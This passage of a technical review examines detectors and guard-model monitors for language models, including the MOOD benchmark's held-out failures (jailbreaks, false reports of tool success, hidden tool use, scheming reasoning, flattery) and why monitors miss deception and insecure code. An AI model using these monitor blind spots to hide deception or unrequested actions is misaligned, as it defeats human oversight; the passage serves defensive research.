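At 95% recall of harmful texts, Ganguly and colleagues report false alarm rates for T3 of 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on the Davidson dataset, two collections of offensive social media posts. They compare these with 75.2% and 61.7% for DuoGuard, a guard model they present as the best baseline. But their own results include stronger baselines, such as Perspective API, a commercial moderation service that had rates of 51.7% and 10.7%. On a third dataset, of public comments, Perspective API had a lower rate than T3, 14.1% compared with 17.2%.

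T3 is also sensitive to the choice of encoder. With a larger encoder of 4 billion parameters, its rates were at least 31% on OffensEval and 18% on the Davidson data. An operator can't assume that a newer or larger encoder will improve the detector.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the safe texts are instructions to an assistant, while the harmful ones are social media posts. A detector could do very well by recognizing posts, without detecting harm at all. Ruling this out would require scoring harmless posts from the same sites and checking that the detector accepts them.

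Style can't be the whole explanation, since simpler detectors could have used it too. Nearest-neighbour distance had rates of 90% on OffensEval and 94% on the Davidson data. T3 evidently detects something that a single distance misses. Part of it could be how posts from one dataset cluster in the test batch, which recall and coverage measure but ordinary distances do not.

T3's results were much weaker on harmful texts that look more like ordinary prompts. On six sets of harmful requests and attacks, its rates ranged from 16% to 88%, depending on the set and the version of the detector. On two of the six, DuoGuard had a clearly better AUROC. This would make sense if much of T3's success on hate speech came from style, though harmful requests may also be harder to recognize than insults.

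Ganguly and colleagues also ran a test in which the safe and harmful texts came from the same source, HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired replies in which people marked the one they preferred. With the preferred replies as the reference and the rejected ones as harmful, T3 and every other method had an AUROC of about 0.5. The researchers attribute this to the reference set, because many of the preferred replies contain profanity and the two replies in a pair are often nearly identical. Their explanation is fair, since a preferred reply is not necessarily safe, but it also means that the test closest to a control for style is too noisy to show whether T3 detects harm or only differences in style.

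The result on 46 attacks that disguise harmful requests as study questions is more encouraging. T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 with 1,250 safe prompts as the reference. This shows that an innocent pretext doesn't always hide an attack. But all 46 attacks came from one method of rewriting requests, so they may share a recognizable phrasing. Harmless study questions in the same phrasing would have made a useful comparison.

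On toxic prompts in 14 languages, one version of T3 had an AUROC of about 0.98 in every language. The researchers attribute this to a pattern of harm that doesn't depend on language, but they did not measure how many harmless prompts in Japanese or Hindi the detector would flag. The good result in English suggests that T3 was not merely detecting foreign languages, but a bank whose customers write in several languages would need to know how often it flags harmless prompts in each one before using it.

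### What the over-refusal test measured

OR-Bench is a benchmark for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects. It contains both safe prompts that models often refuse and toxic prompts. Ganguly and colleagues report a rate of 22.2% for the better version of T3, compared with 43.5% for DuoGuard and 14.8% for Llama Guard, another guard model.

For this test, they fitted T3 to 3,500 of the benchmark's own safe prompts. The result therefore applies to an operator who has already collected thousands of difficult but acceptable requests. It doesn't show how the detector fitted to 40,000 general prompts would treat a customer's harmless question that mentions fraud, which might be far from any of those prompts.

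The figure seems to be the share of toxic prompts that T3 accepted when it accepted 95% of safe ones, rather than a false alarm rate. The test used 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. T3's exact rate is 22.17%, which matches 133 of the 600 toxic prompts but no whole number of the safe ones. The same is true for the disguised study questions, where the reported 4.35% matches 2 of the 46 attacks but no whole number of the 250 safe prompts.

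If the hate speech figures were calculated in the same way, T3 let through 2.0% of the OffensEval posts while flagging 5% of safe prompts, which is still a strong result. But the over-refusal test would lose most of its meaning, because every method would have refused about 5% of the safe prompts by construction. The reported differences would only show how much toxic text each method missed.

### Testing a monitor on failures it has never seen

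Ganguly and colleagues suggest that operators combine T3 with methods for reasoning about borderline cases. Feng and colleagues tested a related combination, in which a guard model classifies a conversation as safe or unsafe and a detector checks whether the conversation resembles the guard model's training data.

Existing guard models pose the same testing problem as general-purpose models, because outsiders cannot be sure which failures were absent from their training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), requires monitors to be built from only a pre-trained model and a restricted training set. That set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, plus 533,620 general instruction-following examples. The labelled conversations pair prompts from HH-RLHF with new replies. One language model wrote the replies at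 varying levels of harmfulness, and another scored them.

The researchers kept seven kinds of failure out of the training set. Four involve unusual prompts:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training;
- deception about tools, where the assistant pretends to have a tool it lacks or reports success after an error;
- hidden tool use, where it takes actions that the user did not request and does not mention them;
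- insecure code.

The other three sets pair ordinary prompts with unusual replies. In the scheming set, the assistant's written reasoning reveals a hidden harmful goal. The sycophancy set contains extreme flattery, and in the controlling set the assistant steers people towards choices that harm them.

The researchers checked that the failures were absent from training by having a language model search samples of the training and test data for each one. It found the relevant failure in 93% to 100% of the test conversations and usually in less than 1% of the training conversations. The highest training figure was 7.8%, for controlling replies, and the researchers attribute most of these matches to the searching model's mistakes. The test conversations also overlapped with the training data in length and reading level. This makes MOOD a better test than one that compares hate speech with instructions,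 at least for the three sets whose prompts come from the same source as the training prompts.

The pre-trained models had probably read about many of these failures. Feng and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because a model learns which behaviour is acceptable mainly in post-training. Their results support this for guard models. The one based on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 caught 90.8% of familiar kinds of unsafe conversation but averaged only 31.3% on the seven new kinds. Whatever the model had read in pre-training did not close that gap. The argument is weaker for factual questions, since a model gets much of its factual knowledge from pre-training.

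### What the detectors add

Feng and colleagues tested several detectors, and two worked best. One measures the perplexity of the whole conversation under a model fine-tuned on the safe conversations. The other measures the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's last-token vector from those of the safe conversations. Both use the assistant's reply, so they are not strictly model-agnostic rejectors, but they don't need access to the assistant's internals.

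The monitor adds the two kinds of score:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ·S_OOD(x).

Without using any of the held-out failures, the researchers chose the largest weight λ that did not lower the share of familiar unsafe conversations the monitor catches. They set the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. For the 9-billion-parameter model, Feng and colleagues measured the following shares of failures caught.

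| Held-out failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
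| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The paper's headline averages are higher, rising from 38.8% to 45.7% with both detectors, because they also include the familiar unsafe conversations. The improvement is about the same with or without those conversations. It is largest for jailbreaks, where the share the monitor caught rose from less than half to 70%.

The gain also depends on the permitted false alarm rate. At 0.5%, the two detectors together raised the headline average by less than 2 percentage points, and at 2% by about 6. With both detectors, a guard model based on Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 36.7%, slightly more than the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard model without them. Detectors take little compute, so they are a practical addition for an operator who can't run a large monitor. But they added only 0.4 points on the largest Gemma model, which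 Feng and colleagues suspect they trained with unsuitable settings.

An operator could also train the guard model on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues tried this by adding six of the seven sets to the training data and testing on the seventh. With no detector, the resulting guard models had an average catch rate of 51.8% on the seven sets, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. The catch rate reached 81.6% for scheming and 40.7% for hidden tool use.

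Some of this improvement came from similarities between the sets, such as the two that involve tools, and the rate for insecure code was still only 1.9%. The researchers conclude that varied training data alone is not enough. That seems right, but their results also suggest that an operator who can collect labelled examples of related failures should do so before relying on a detector.

### Why deception and insecure code get through

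Because perplexity depends on an average over all tokens, a few improbable ones hardly change it. Suppose the tokens in an ordinary 500-token conversation have an average negative log probability of 2, which gives a perplexity of e², or about 7.4. If ten tokens rise to 8, the average becomes 2.12 and the perplexity only about 8.3. If half of the tokens rise to 3 instead, as might happen in a gushing reply, the perplexity rises to about 12.2. Feng and colleagues found roughly this pattern in their examples, where flattery produced many improbable tokens and a deceptive tool conversation produced very few.

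Adding perplexity alone lowered the catch rate for hidden tool use from 2.8% to 0.1%. Tool calls follow a fixed format, which may make them easy to predict. If so, they would lower the average perplexity and make the conversation look more familiar than ordinary chat.

The Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness. It relies on a model's vectors, and training can remove distinctions from them that do not help with the model's task, as it did in the fine-tuned classifiers. Little in the guard model's training data required it to represent whether a database query is secure, or whether the assistant's last sentence agrees with an error message a few lines earlier. Feng and colleagues plotted the vectors of their largest Qwen model and found that familiar conversations lie mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Insecure code and tool deception lie further from this line than the other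 failures do. Adding the distance improved the catch rates for these two failures most in relative terms, but the rates started near zero and stayed below 4% even on this model.

How the monitor combines the scores may also contribute. Feng and colleagues describe flagging a conversation if it looks either unsafe or unfamiliar, but their formula adds the two scores. If the guard model gives a piece of insecure code a score of −8 and the detector adds 5, the total is −3, which could be well below the threshold. A confident mistake by the guard model can therefore cancel a warning from the detector. Using a separate threshold for each score would avoid this, although the two thresholds would have to share the 1% false-alarm allowance.

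### Harmless conversations in an unfamiliar language

MOOD also includes 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added it flagged 10.9%, and with Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%, although the rate on familiar safe conversations was still only 1%. The same monitor caught only 1.8% of insecure code, so it flagged a harmless change of language far more often than a security flaw.

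Feng and colleagues then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data. The false alarm rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and the average catch rate for failures stayed at 44.8% by the paper's measure.

Twenty examples can matter among tens of thousands because the distance formula divides by the variance in each direction. Suppose the 40,000 reference conversations have a variance of 0.001 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 5 units from the mean in that direction. That direction then adds 25/0.001 = 25,000 to the squared distance of each Swahili conversation. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the reference set raises the variance to about 0.0135, which reduces the contribution to about 1,850.

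This is an advantage for an operator who reviews flagged conversations. Once the bank notices that its detector is rejecting Swahili speakers, it can fix most of the problem in an afternoon without retraining the assistant. Until then, nearly all of those customers receive no answer. The same would presumably apply to other unfamiliar languages.

The wider variance also applies to every conversation in that direction, including harmful ones. None of the seven sets of failures includes unsafe conversations in Swahili, so it is unclear how many the updated detector would catch. If the guard model understands Swahili poorly, the update could remove the only warning.

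### Judging the prompt and reply together

A prompt can be too ambiguous to judge without its answer. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to kill a child, which could concern violence or a "child process" on a computer. The model's reply usually shows which meaning applies.

PROOD needs a named category, such as "harmful or illegal" or "impossible to answer". A language model writes 200 prompts that fit the category and 200 that do not, and the target model answers them all. An encoder turns each prompt and reply into vectors, which the system joins into one vector Z. It then fits one Gaussian to the examples that fit the category and another to those that do not, and computes

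Λ(Z) = log [p₊(Z) / p₋(Z)].

A higher score means the new pair looks more like the examples in the category. 400 examples are too few to estimate a full covariance matrix, and an attempt to do so failed completely, so PROOD keeps only the variance of each coordinate and the covariance between matching coordinates of the prompt and reply. It can update the score as the model writes and often decide within 20 tokens, so a rejected request uses little computing time.

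On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, PROOD had an F1 score of 0.934, compared with 0.871 for the best competitor. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct.) The harmless prompts came from a different dataset, so differences in style could have helped detection here, as they could for T3. OR-Bench is a fairer test because it supplied both the safe and toxic prompts. PROOD's advantage there was small, with an average F1 of 0.927 compared with 0.911 for GPT-4, an older general model that judged the prompts directly.

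PROOD uses the reply, so it is not model-agnostic. It also differs from T3 in what it treats as unfamiliar. As Tint acknowledges, PROOD detects only departures that someone has named and generated examples for. In practice, it is closer to a small guard model trained on synthetic data than to a detector of anything unusual.

### Inventing the unfamiliar inputs

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) also use a language model to write examples, but they train a classifier on them directly. For near shift, they show the language model some familiar texts and ask for related ones from outside the task. For far shift, the model writes a few examples of another kind of text, such as maths problems, then uses them as a guide for writing more. The classifier learns the original labels plus an extra one for outliers, like the bank's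 78th label, "none of these".

In these tests, the familiar texts were public comments or conversations labelled for harm. When the classifier accepted 95% of them, it accepted no maths or programming problems. On four near shifts, where the outliers were more like the familiar texts, it accepted between 10% and 66% of the outliers. The best of four confidence scores from a model trained without outliers accepted between 62% and 92%. The hardest outliers to detect were new categories of harm from the same dataset as the familiar texts. Even a classifier trained on real examples of those categories accepted 22% of them in one test and 51% in the other, so the synthetic data was only partly responsible for the poor results.

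This approach requires the operator to guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like, rather than assume that nothing is known about them, and the detector is reliable only to the extent that the guess is right. A classifier whose only training outliers were synthetic hate speech accepted maths problems at a rate 41 percentage points higher than one trained on real hate speech. A good guess can also cover similar cases. After Abbas and colleagues added synthetic maths problems to the training data, the classifier rejected programming problems perfectly, although it had seen none.

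This is probably a sensible trade for the bank. Its staff know that customers ask about mortgages, insurance and other companies' products, and a language model can write thousands of such questions cheaply. The bank could still run a distance-based detector alongside the classifier for questions nobody thought of. An operator who worries mainly about new attacks has less to gain, because they are hard to anticipate.

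### Approved requests and correct answers

Like a detector fitted to fine-tuning data, T3 checks for approved use, not correct answers. Ganguly and colleagues describe its test as the question "Does this still look like typical safe usage?" A request for the current overdraft rate passes even if the assistant then quotes last year's rate.

Reading the reply helps only if the mistake makes the reply look unusual. In one example from MOOD's tool deception set, which closely resembles the overdraft case, a user asks for a new music playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. The request is ordinary, and the false reply reads just like a true one. With both detectors, the monitor caught 0.7% of such conversations.

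A developer can make a detector's flags more informative about errors by choosing the reference set according to measured performance. Abbas and colleagues did this with a reward model, which scores other models' answers during training. On a standard benchmark, the reward model picked the better of two answers 98% of the time for chat but only 58% of the time for reasoning. They therefore treated chat as familiar and reasoning as unfamiliar, and a detector trained on synthetic examples told the two apart with 94.8% accuracy. Its flags were informative about errors because the benchmark had already shown that the reward model was weak at reasoning.

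## Whether unfamiliar inputs are the ones a model gets wrong

Abbas and colleagues knew that their reward model was weak at reasoning before they set a detector to treat reasoning as unfamiliar. Most operators instead choose the reference examples first and assume that the model will make most of its mistakes on inputs that do not resemble them. Supporters who offer a detector as protection against wrong answers rely on this assumption, which sceptics doubt.

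### The distribution and the model's scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, separate the inputs that resemble the training data from the inputs that a model gets right. They call the second set the model's scope. If f(x) is the model's answer to x and Ω(x) is the correct answer, the scope of f is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

A perfect rejector of errors would accept every input in this set and reject all others. The scope depends on the model. If the bank trains two classifiers on the same messages, they share a reference distribution, but each makes its own mistakes and so has its own scope.

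Unfamiliar inputs and the inputs a model gets wrong can differ in two ways. A model can answer an unfamiliar input correctly, as when the bank's classifier understands a request in heavy slang. A perfect OOD detector would reject that request and make the system less useful. A model can also get a familiar input wrong, as when it confuses two kinds of transfer. The detector would accept that message, and the customer would end up in the wrong queue. When the unfamiliar inputs belong to new classes, only the second mismatch can occur, because the classifier has no correct label to give them.

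Guérin and colleagues also argue that errors are a matter of fact, but someone has to choose where a distribution ends. One of their networks correctly classified 93.7% of a set of small photographs. As they brightened the photographs in three steps, accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. These figures don't show at which step the photographs become out-of-distribution, and an operator who drew the line at the first step would reject a set of photographs even though the network classifies four in five of them correctly. The argument is a little weaker for generated text, since people can disagree about whether a summary is good enough.

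### How many errors a perfect detector misses

Guérin and colleagues measured the mismatch by pairing each of three image datasets with nine kinds of unfamiliar input. Three kinds contained new classes, three were covariate shifts (brightening, blurring and pixelation), and three were attacks that alter an image to fool the model. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 scenarios. The researchers knew which source each image came from, so they could simulate an OOD detector that never errs and count how many of the network's mistakes it caught.

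In the 18 scenarios with new classes, a perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the mistakes. The mistakes it missed were all on familiar images. It missed more under covariate shifts and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

These shares depend on how much of the test is unfamiliar. If the network with 93.7% accuracy is tested on 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 from new classes, it makes 630 mistakes on the first group and 10,000 on the second, so the perfect detector misses about 6% of the mistakes. If only 100 of 10,000 images are from new classes, the network makes about 624 mistakes on familiar images and 100 on the others, and the same detector misses 86%. A bank whose customers rarely ask about anything but banking is much closer to the second case.

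Perfect detection can also withhold many correct answers, as the brightened photographs show. With 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 at the second level of brightening, the perfect detector catches 4,480 of 5,110 mistakes, or 88%. But it also rejects 5,520 correct answers, more than half of everything it rejects.

Guérin and colleagues then ran six real detectors on the 54 scenarios. The detectors ranked differently on recognizing unfamiliar images than on catching errors, so a good OOD score is not a safe basis for choosing one to catch errors. They also slightly improved one detector, which draws a box around the training examples in each class. A few examples that the network had misclassified stretched these boxes. Leaving those examples out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, and about 68% of flags were still correct. This change takes little extra work, but it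 requires knowing which training examples the network got wrong.

Language models add a limit because they can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. A rejector that uses only the input gives the question the same score both times, so it must accept both answers or reject both, however good its distance measure is.

### Ranking summaries and translations

Ren and colleagues made the clearest early comparison of detection with answer quality in text, using a summarizer trained on BBC articles. When they used perplexity to pick out articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the AUROC was 0.424, slightly worse than guessing. The relative Mahalanobis distance, computed on the vectors of the summaries, reached 0.958. The shift did cause some failures, and the model often summarized CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

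The researchers then asked crowd workers to rate summaries of BBC articles, CNN and Daily Mail articles, Reddit posts and chat dialogues on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs that a score ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. A τ of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
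|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance of the input | 0.015 | 0.336 |
| Relative distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and distance of the summary | 0.250 | 0.415 |

The distance would be almost useless to an operator who summarizes only BBC articles. Ignoring ties, its τ of 0.053 on those articles means that it ordered about 53% of pairs correctly, compared with 63% for perplexity. It did well on the mixture, probably because it separated the sources and the model summarized some of them much worse than others.

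The combined score in the last row adds each summary's percentile ranks on the two measures. A linear regression did slightly better on the mixture, with a τ of 0.422, but Ren and colleagues had to train it on examples with quality scores. The measures complement each other because perplexity predicts quality less well as inputs become less familiar, with a τ of only 0.068 on chat dialogues. These results are good evidence for the supporters' case, at least for a specialized model that receives material from several sources.

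It also shows why detecting an unfamiliar input should not by itself decide whether a model abstains. When Ren and colleagues used the combined score to withhold more and more summaries, the summaries of Reddit posts and dialogues went first. Nearly all the summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles remained until about 30% of all summaries were gone, although the relative distance easily distinguished these articles from the training data. A binary classifier distinguished them even better, with an AUROC of 0.989, but it gave similar scores to sources near to and far from the training data. The researchers therefore thought the relative distance was better suited to deciding what to withhold.

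Their translation model had a harmless detection failure. Legal texts came from a different source than its training data, but the relative distance of the output had an AUROC of 0.355 on them, so it tended to rate them as more familiar than texts from the training source. The model translated legal texts well, so accepting them was the right decision.

Over all the translation data, the distance of the input had a τ of 0.195, compared with 0.286 for perplexity and 0.361 for the two together. Distance alone beat perplexity only when the operator withheld more than about 65% of translations, which few services could tolerate.

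### Errors on questions from a familiar source

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* compares distance scores with the model's own confidence on a wider range of tasks. The simplest measure of confidence is sequence probability, the probability that the model assigns to its whole answer. The table gives prediction rejection ratios for Mistral 7B, computed up to 50% rejection. A ratio of 0 means a score does no better than withholding answers at random.

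| Task | Sequence probability | Mahalanobis distance | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a conversation | 0.33 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Trivia | 0.63 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Multiple-choice exams | 0.47 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| School maths problems | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| News summaries | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| French to English | 0.31 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| German to English | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

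The summaries are scored for factual consistency and the translations with a learned quality measure called COMET. The second model, Stable LM 2 with 12 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Averaged over the four question-answering tasks, this model's ratio was 0.43 for sequence probability, 0.02 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.00 for the relative Mahalanobis distance.

These results are bad for distance scores, but they test only part of the supporters' claim. The benchmark fits each detector to 1,000 training examples from the same dataset it is tested on, so hardly any test question is unfamiliar. A supporter could fairly reply that nobody should expect an OOD detector to find errors where there is no shift. But most of the bank's traffic is also familiar, and on these figures a distance score would barely help catch ordinary mistakes. Adding a shift doesn't always help either,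 since Salimbeni and colleagues got near-random results on unfamiliar exam questions.

The maths problems are a partial exception. A hybrid of distance and confidence scored 0.50 on maths with Stable LM, against 0.43 for perplexity alone. On the other three question-answering tasks, the hybrid matched perplexity to two decimal places, so distance added nothing measurable. Answer length may explain the difference. The benchmark takes its vectors from the generated answer, which is typically over a hundred tokens of working for a maths problem and three or four tokens for the other questions. An error in a long calculation may affect the vectors in ways that an error in a one-word answer can't.

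The model's own confidence is also less reliable on long answers. Over all tasks and both models, the ratio for sequence probability fell from 0.71 on answers of one or two characters to 0.26 on answers of more than 210 characters. It was negative on news summaries from Stable LM. A long answer has many acceptable wordings, which lowers the probability of each one without making the answer worse.

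Generating several answers and checking whether they agree in meaning worked about equally well at both extremes, with ratios of 0.64 and 0.63, but each extra answer takes more compute. The Mahalanobis distance was no substitute, since its ratio on the longest answers was −0.14. Both models are small by current standards, and larger models may estimate the reliability of their own answers more accurately.

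### Fitting the detector to correct answers

Vazhentsev and colleagues obtained much better results from the same basic distance by computing it for each token of the answer and then averaging the distances. Earlier methods average the vectors first, so opposite deviations can cancel, as in Hofmann and colleagues' two-token texts. Squared distances can't cancel because they are never negative.

They also fit the mean and covariance only to tokens from answers that meet a quality standard. The standard is an exact match for questions with a short, definite answer, and for other tasks a score of at least 0.3 from a model that measures factual consistency. This selection alone raised the prediction rejection ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on a medical dataset and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

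Each layer of the model has its own average distance. Vazhentsev and colleagues compress these distances into ten numbers, then train a linear regression to predict the quality of the answer from them. One version adds sequence probability as an eleventh input. With Llama 3.1 8B, this version had a much higher ratio than sequence probability alone on multiple-choice exams (0.816 against 0.405) and maths problems (0.642 against 0.380). Its ratio was only slightly higher on trivia (0.702 against 0.687) and was lower on questions about a conversation (0.419 against 0.450). The method adds 5% to 8% to the running time, while methods that compare several answers add 315% to 700%.

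The improvement is less reliable on new tasks. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the regression on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, the ratio on TruthfulQA fell from 0.353 to 0.122, well below the 0.277 for sequence probability. A variant that merges the rankings from the regression and from sequence probability did better, with 0.283 on TruthfulQA. On the multiple-choice exams its ratio was 0.770, higher than the 0.609 it achieved after training on such exams. Training on the right task should help, so this odd result suggests some caution about how far the exam results will generalize.

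This rejector is no longer model-agnostic, because it uses the answer as input and its reference set consists of answers that this particular model got right. To build that set, the bank would have to collect its assistant's answers, pay clerks to mark them, and repeat the work whenever it changed the model. It would also need access to the model's internals. In effect, the method predicts errors from distances. Its success shows that a model's vectors contain information about mistakes, but not that mistakes happen on unfamiliar questions.

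### Comparing right answers with wrong ones

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the same lesson from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the theorem behind the likelihood ratio. Instead of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, they compare inputs that the classifier gets right with inputs that it gets wrong. The best possible score is then

s(x) = p_correct(x) / p_wrong(x),

where p_correct and p_wrong describe how likely the input is within each group. For any share of correct answers that the operator is willing to lose, withholding the inputs with the lowest ratios lets through the fewest wrong answers. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs can appear in either group, so the method has no need to decide where the distribution ends.

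Neither density is known in practice, so one approximation replaces them with distances to neighbours. The score is then log(v/u), where u is the distance from the input to the k-th nearest training example that the classifier got right, and v is the distance to the k-th nearest that it got wrong.

Two invented messages show how this can reverse a decision. The first is 1 unit from the nearest correctly classified bank message and 0.5 from the nearest misclassified one. An ordinary nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 uses the distance of 0.5 and classes the message as familiar, but log(0.5/1) is −0.69, which is a warning. The second is 2 units from the nearest correctly classified message and 8 from the nearest misclassified one. The ordinary detector rates it as less familiar than the first, but it scores log(8/2) = 1.39, so the system should answer it.

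Heng and Soh tested a small language model that predicts star ratings from Amazon reviews. They included reviews that differ from its training data but use the same ratings, which is a covariate shift. On this shift, the error rate on answered reviews, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 22.2% for the plain Mahalanobis distance, 21.3% for the nearest-neighbour distance and 13.9% for the classifier's own confidence. Modelling the errors as well lowered the averages for the two distances to 14.4% and 14.2%. Combining the improved Mahalanobis distance with confidence gave 13.6%, the best result in the comparison.

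Most of the improvement therefore came from using information about the classifier's mistakes, and adding the improved distances to confidence gained only 0.3 percentage points over confidence alone. Plain distance also did badly on reviews without the shift, averaging 20.6% compared with 12.2% for confidence. Combining the improved distances with confidence helped more on images, so the small gain may be specific to reviews or to this model. Heng and Soh leave generative language models to future work.

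### Rejecting where the expected loss is high

A ratio of distributions can be a basis for rejecting inputs without measuring their novelty. In *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, Soen, Husain and colleagues (2024) start with the data distribution P and look for an "idealized" distribution Q on which a given model does well. They penalize Q for moving too far from P, so that it doesn't collapse onto the single easiest input. The system rejects an input if Q gives it much less weight than P does.

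With one common penalty, the ratio has a simple form. If L(x) is the model's expected loss on x and λ sets the strength of the penalty,

ρ(x) = exp(−L(x)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the average of ρ over the data equal to 1. Imagine that half of the bank's messages have an expected loss of 0.1 and half have 1.5. With λ = 1, the two exponentials are 0.905 and 0.223, and their average, Z, is 0.564. The ratios are about 1.6 and 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects the difficult half. Both halves are equally common in the data, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have no reason to prefer either.

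L(x) is hard to estimate without knowing the right answer. Soen and colleagues estimate it from the classifier's own probabilities, after adjusting them so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The method then becomes a rule about the model's confidence, and under ideal conditions it is the same as Chow's rule. In tests on gas-sensor readings, records of human movement and handwritten digits, it matched or beat several rejectors that need extra training. None of these tests used text, and all the test data came from the same sources as the training data. If the bank's customers start to ask new kinds of question, the adjusted probabilities may no longer be accurate, and the method would not detect the change.

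A more recent proposal keeps distance as a safeguard against exactly that. Schmaltz (2026), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, changes how a classifier turns its raw scores into probabilities, so that three things have to agree before it reports high confidence. The similarity q counts how many of the nearest training examples in a row the model classified correctly with the same label as the new input. The distance term d runs from 1 for an input very close to the training data to 0 for one further away than anything in a held-out set. The magnitude z is the ordinary raw score of a label. The probability of label i is

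p_i = (2 + q)^(d·z_i) / Σ_c (2 + q)^(d·z_c).

Suppose the bank's classifier had only two labels, with raw scores of 2 and 0. If q is 3 and d is 1, the first label gets 5²/(5² + 1), or 96%. If the nearest example is one the model got wrong, q is 0 and the probability drops to 80%. If the message is further out than anything seen before, d is 0 and both labels get 50%, whatever the raw scores are.

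Schmaltz tested this on top of pre-trained language models, using film reviews with social media posts as the unfamiliar texts, and on judging whether factual statements are true. He reports that it was more robust to such shifts than methods that only adjust the usual probabilities, and that it still accepted a useful share of familiar inputs. It seems sensible to use distance to withdraw unfounded confidence, and the record of right and wrong answers to find ordinary errors. As with Vazhentsev and colleagues' method, the drawback is that the rejector depends on the model.

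### Rare facts in the training data

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that unfamiliarity matters for general-purpose models. The researchers counted the pre-training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, accuracy rose from about 25% on questions with around ten such documents to more than 55% on those with around ten thousand. They also trained a model after deleting some of the relevant documents, and it did worse on the affected questions, which shows that rarity was a cause of the errors.

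Later work suggests that the link depends on the task. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024), Wang, Antoniades and colleagues compared the outputs of open models with phrases in their training corpus. The outputs were most closely tied to phrase frequency on factual questions, while translation and mathematical reasoning relied more on generalization. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy and colleagues studied o1, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers. The model was much better than its predecessors on uncommon versions of simple tasks, but it still did better when the correct answer was probable text.

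Supporters can reasonably cite these studies as evidence that a model's errors are related to its training data, but the studies don't show that the detectors work. Kandpal and colleagues' count uses the correct answer, which an operator doesn't have when the question arrives. A distance between vectors is also a poor substitute for the count. A question about who was mayor in 1950 has nearly the same form and topic whether it concerns London or a village with one web page, so the two versions may get similar scores. A model that can search for documents also depends less on what it memorized in training, as Kandpal and colleagues found when they gave models relevant text.

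The frequency studies suggest a different kind of rejector, which would look up how often the names in a question occur in the training data. If that data is open, the bank could build this today with the search tools described earlier. The rejector would be model-agnostic in the strict sense and might catch questions about obscure people and places, but it would not catch an arithmetic error in an answer about an overdraft.

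### A test for current models

Most of the evidence above comes from image classifiers or from small language models of 2024 or earlier. To settle the question for a current general-purpose model, researchers would have to test whether unfamiliarity predicts errors that the model's confidence does not. They could collect 10,000 new questions with checkable answers from several tasks. For each question, they would record the best available measure of the model's confidence in its answer and an unfamiliarity score computed from the question alone, using the model's real training data.

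They should then withhold 10% of the answers within each task, first using confidence alone and then using both numbers together. They should set the rule for combining the numbers beforehand, using other questions. Working within each task matters because, as happened with the BBC summarizer, a score that only reflects which source a question comes from can appear to predict errors when the sources differ in difficulty.

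Suppose the error rate among the 9,000 remaining answers is 7% when the system uses only confidence to decide when to abstain. If adding unfamiliarity lowers the rate to 5%, the system makes 180 fewer mistakes, far more than chance would explain, and the sceptics are wrong about such models. If the rate stays at 7%, the detector doesn't help prevent errors for an operator who already has the model's confidence. Outsiders could run this test now on an open model, but only the developers can run it on the strongest models, because only they have the training data.

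## Missed shifts and false alarms outside benchmark tests

Some operators want to reject unfamiliar requests even when the model could answer them, as the bank might with medical questions. A detector can serve this purpose even if unfamiliarity doesn't predict errors, but it must catch unfamiliar requests in real traffic and accept most legitimate ones. A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that it will do either.

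### Distinctions that training leaves out

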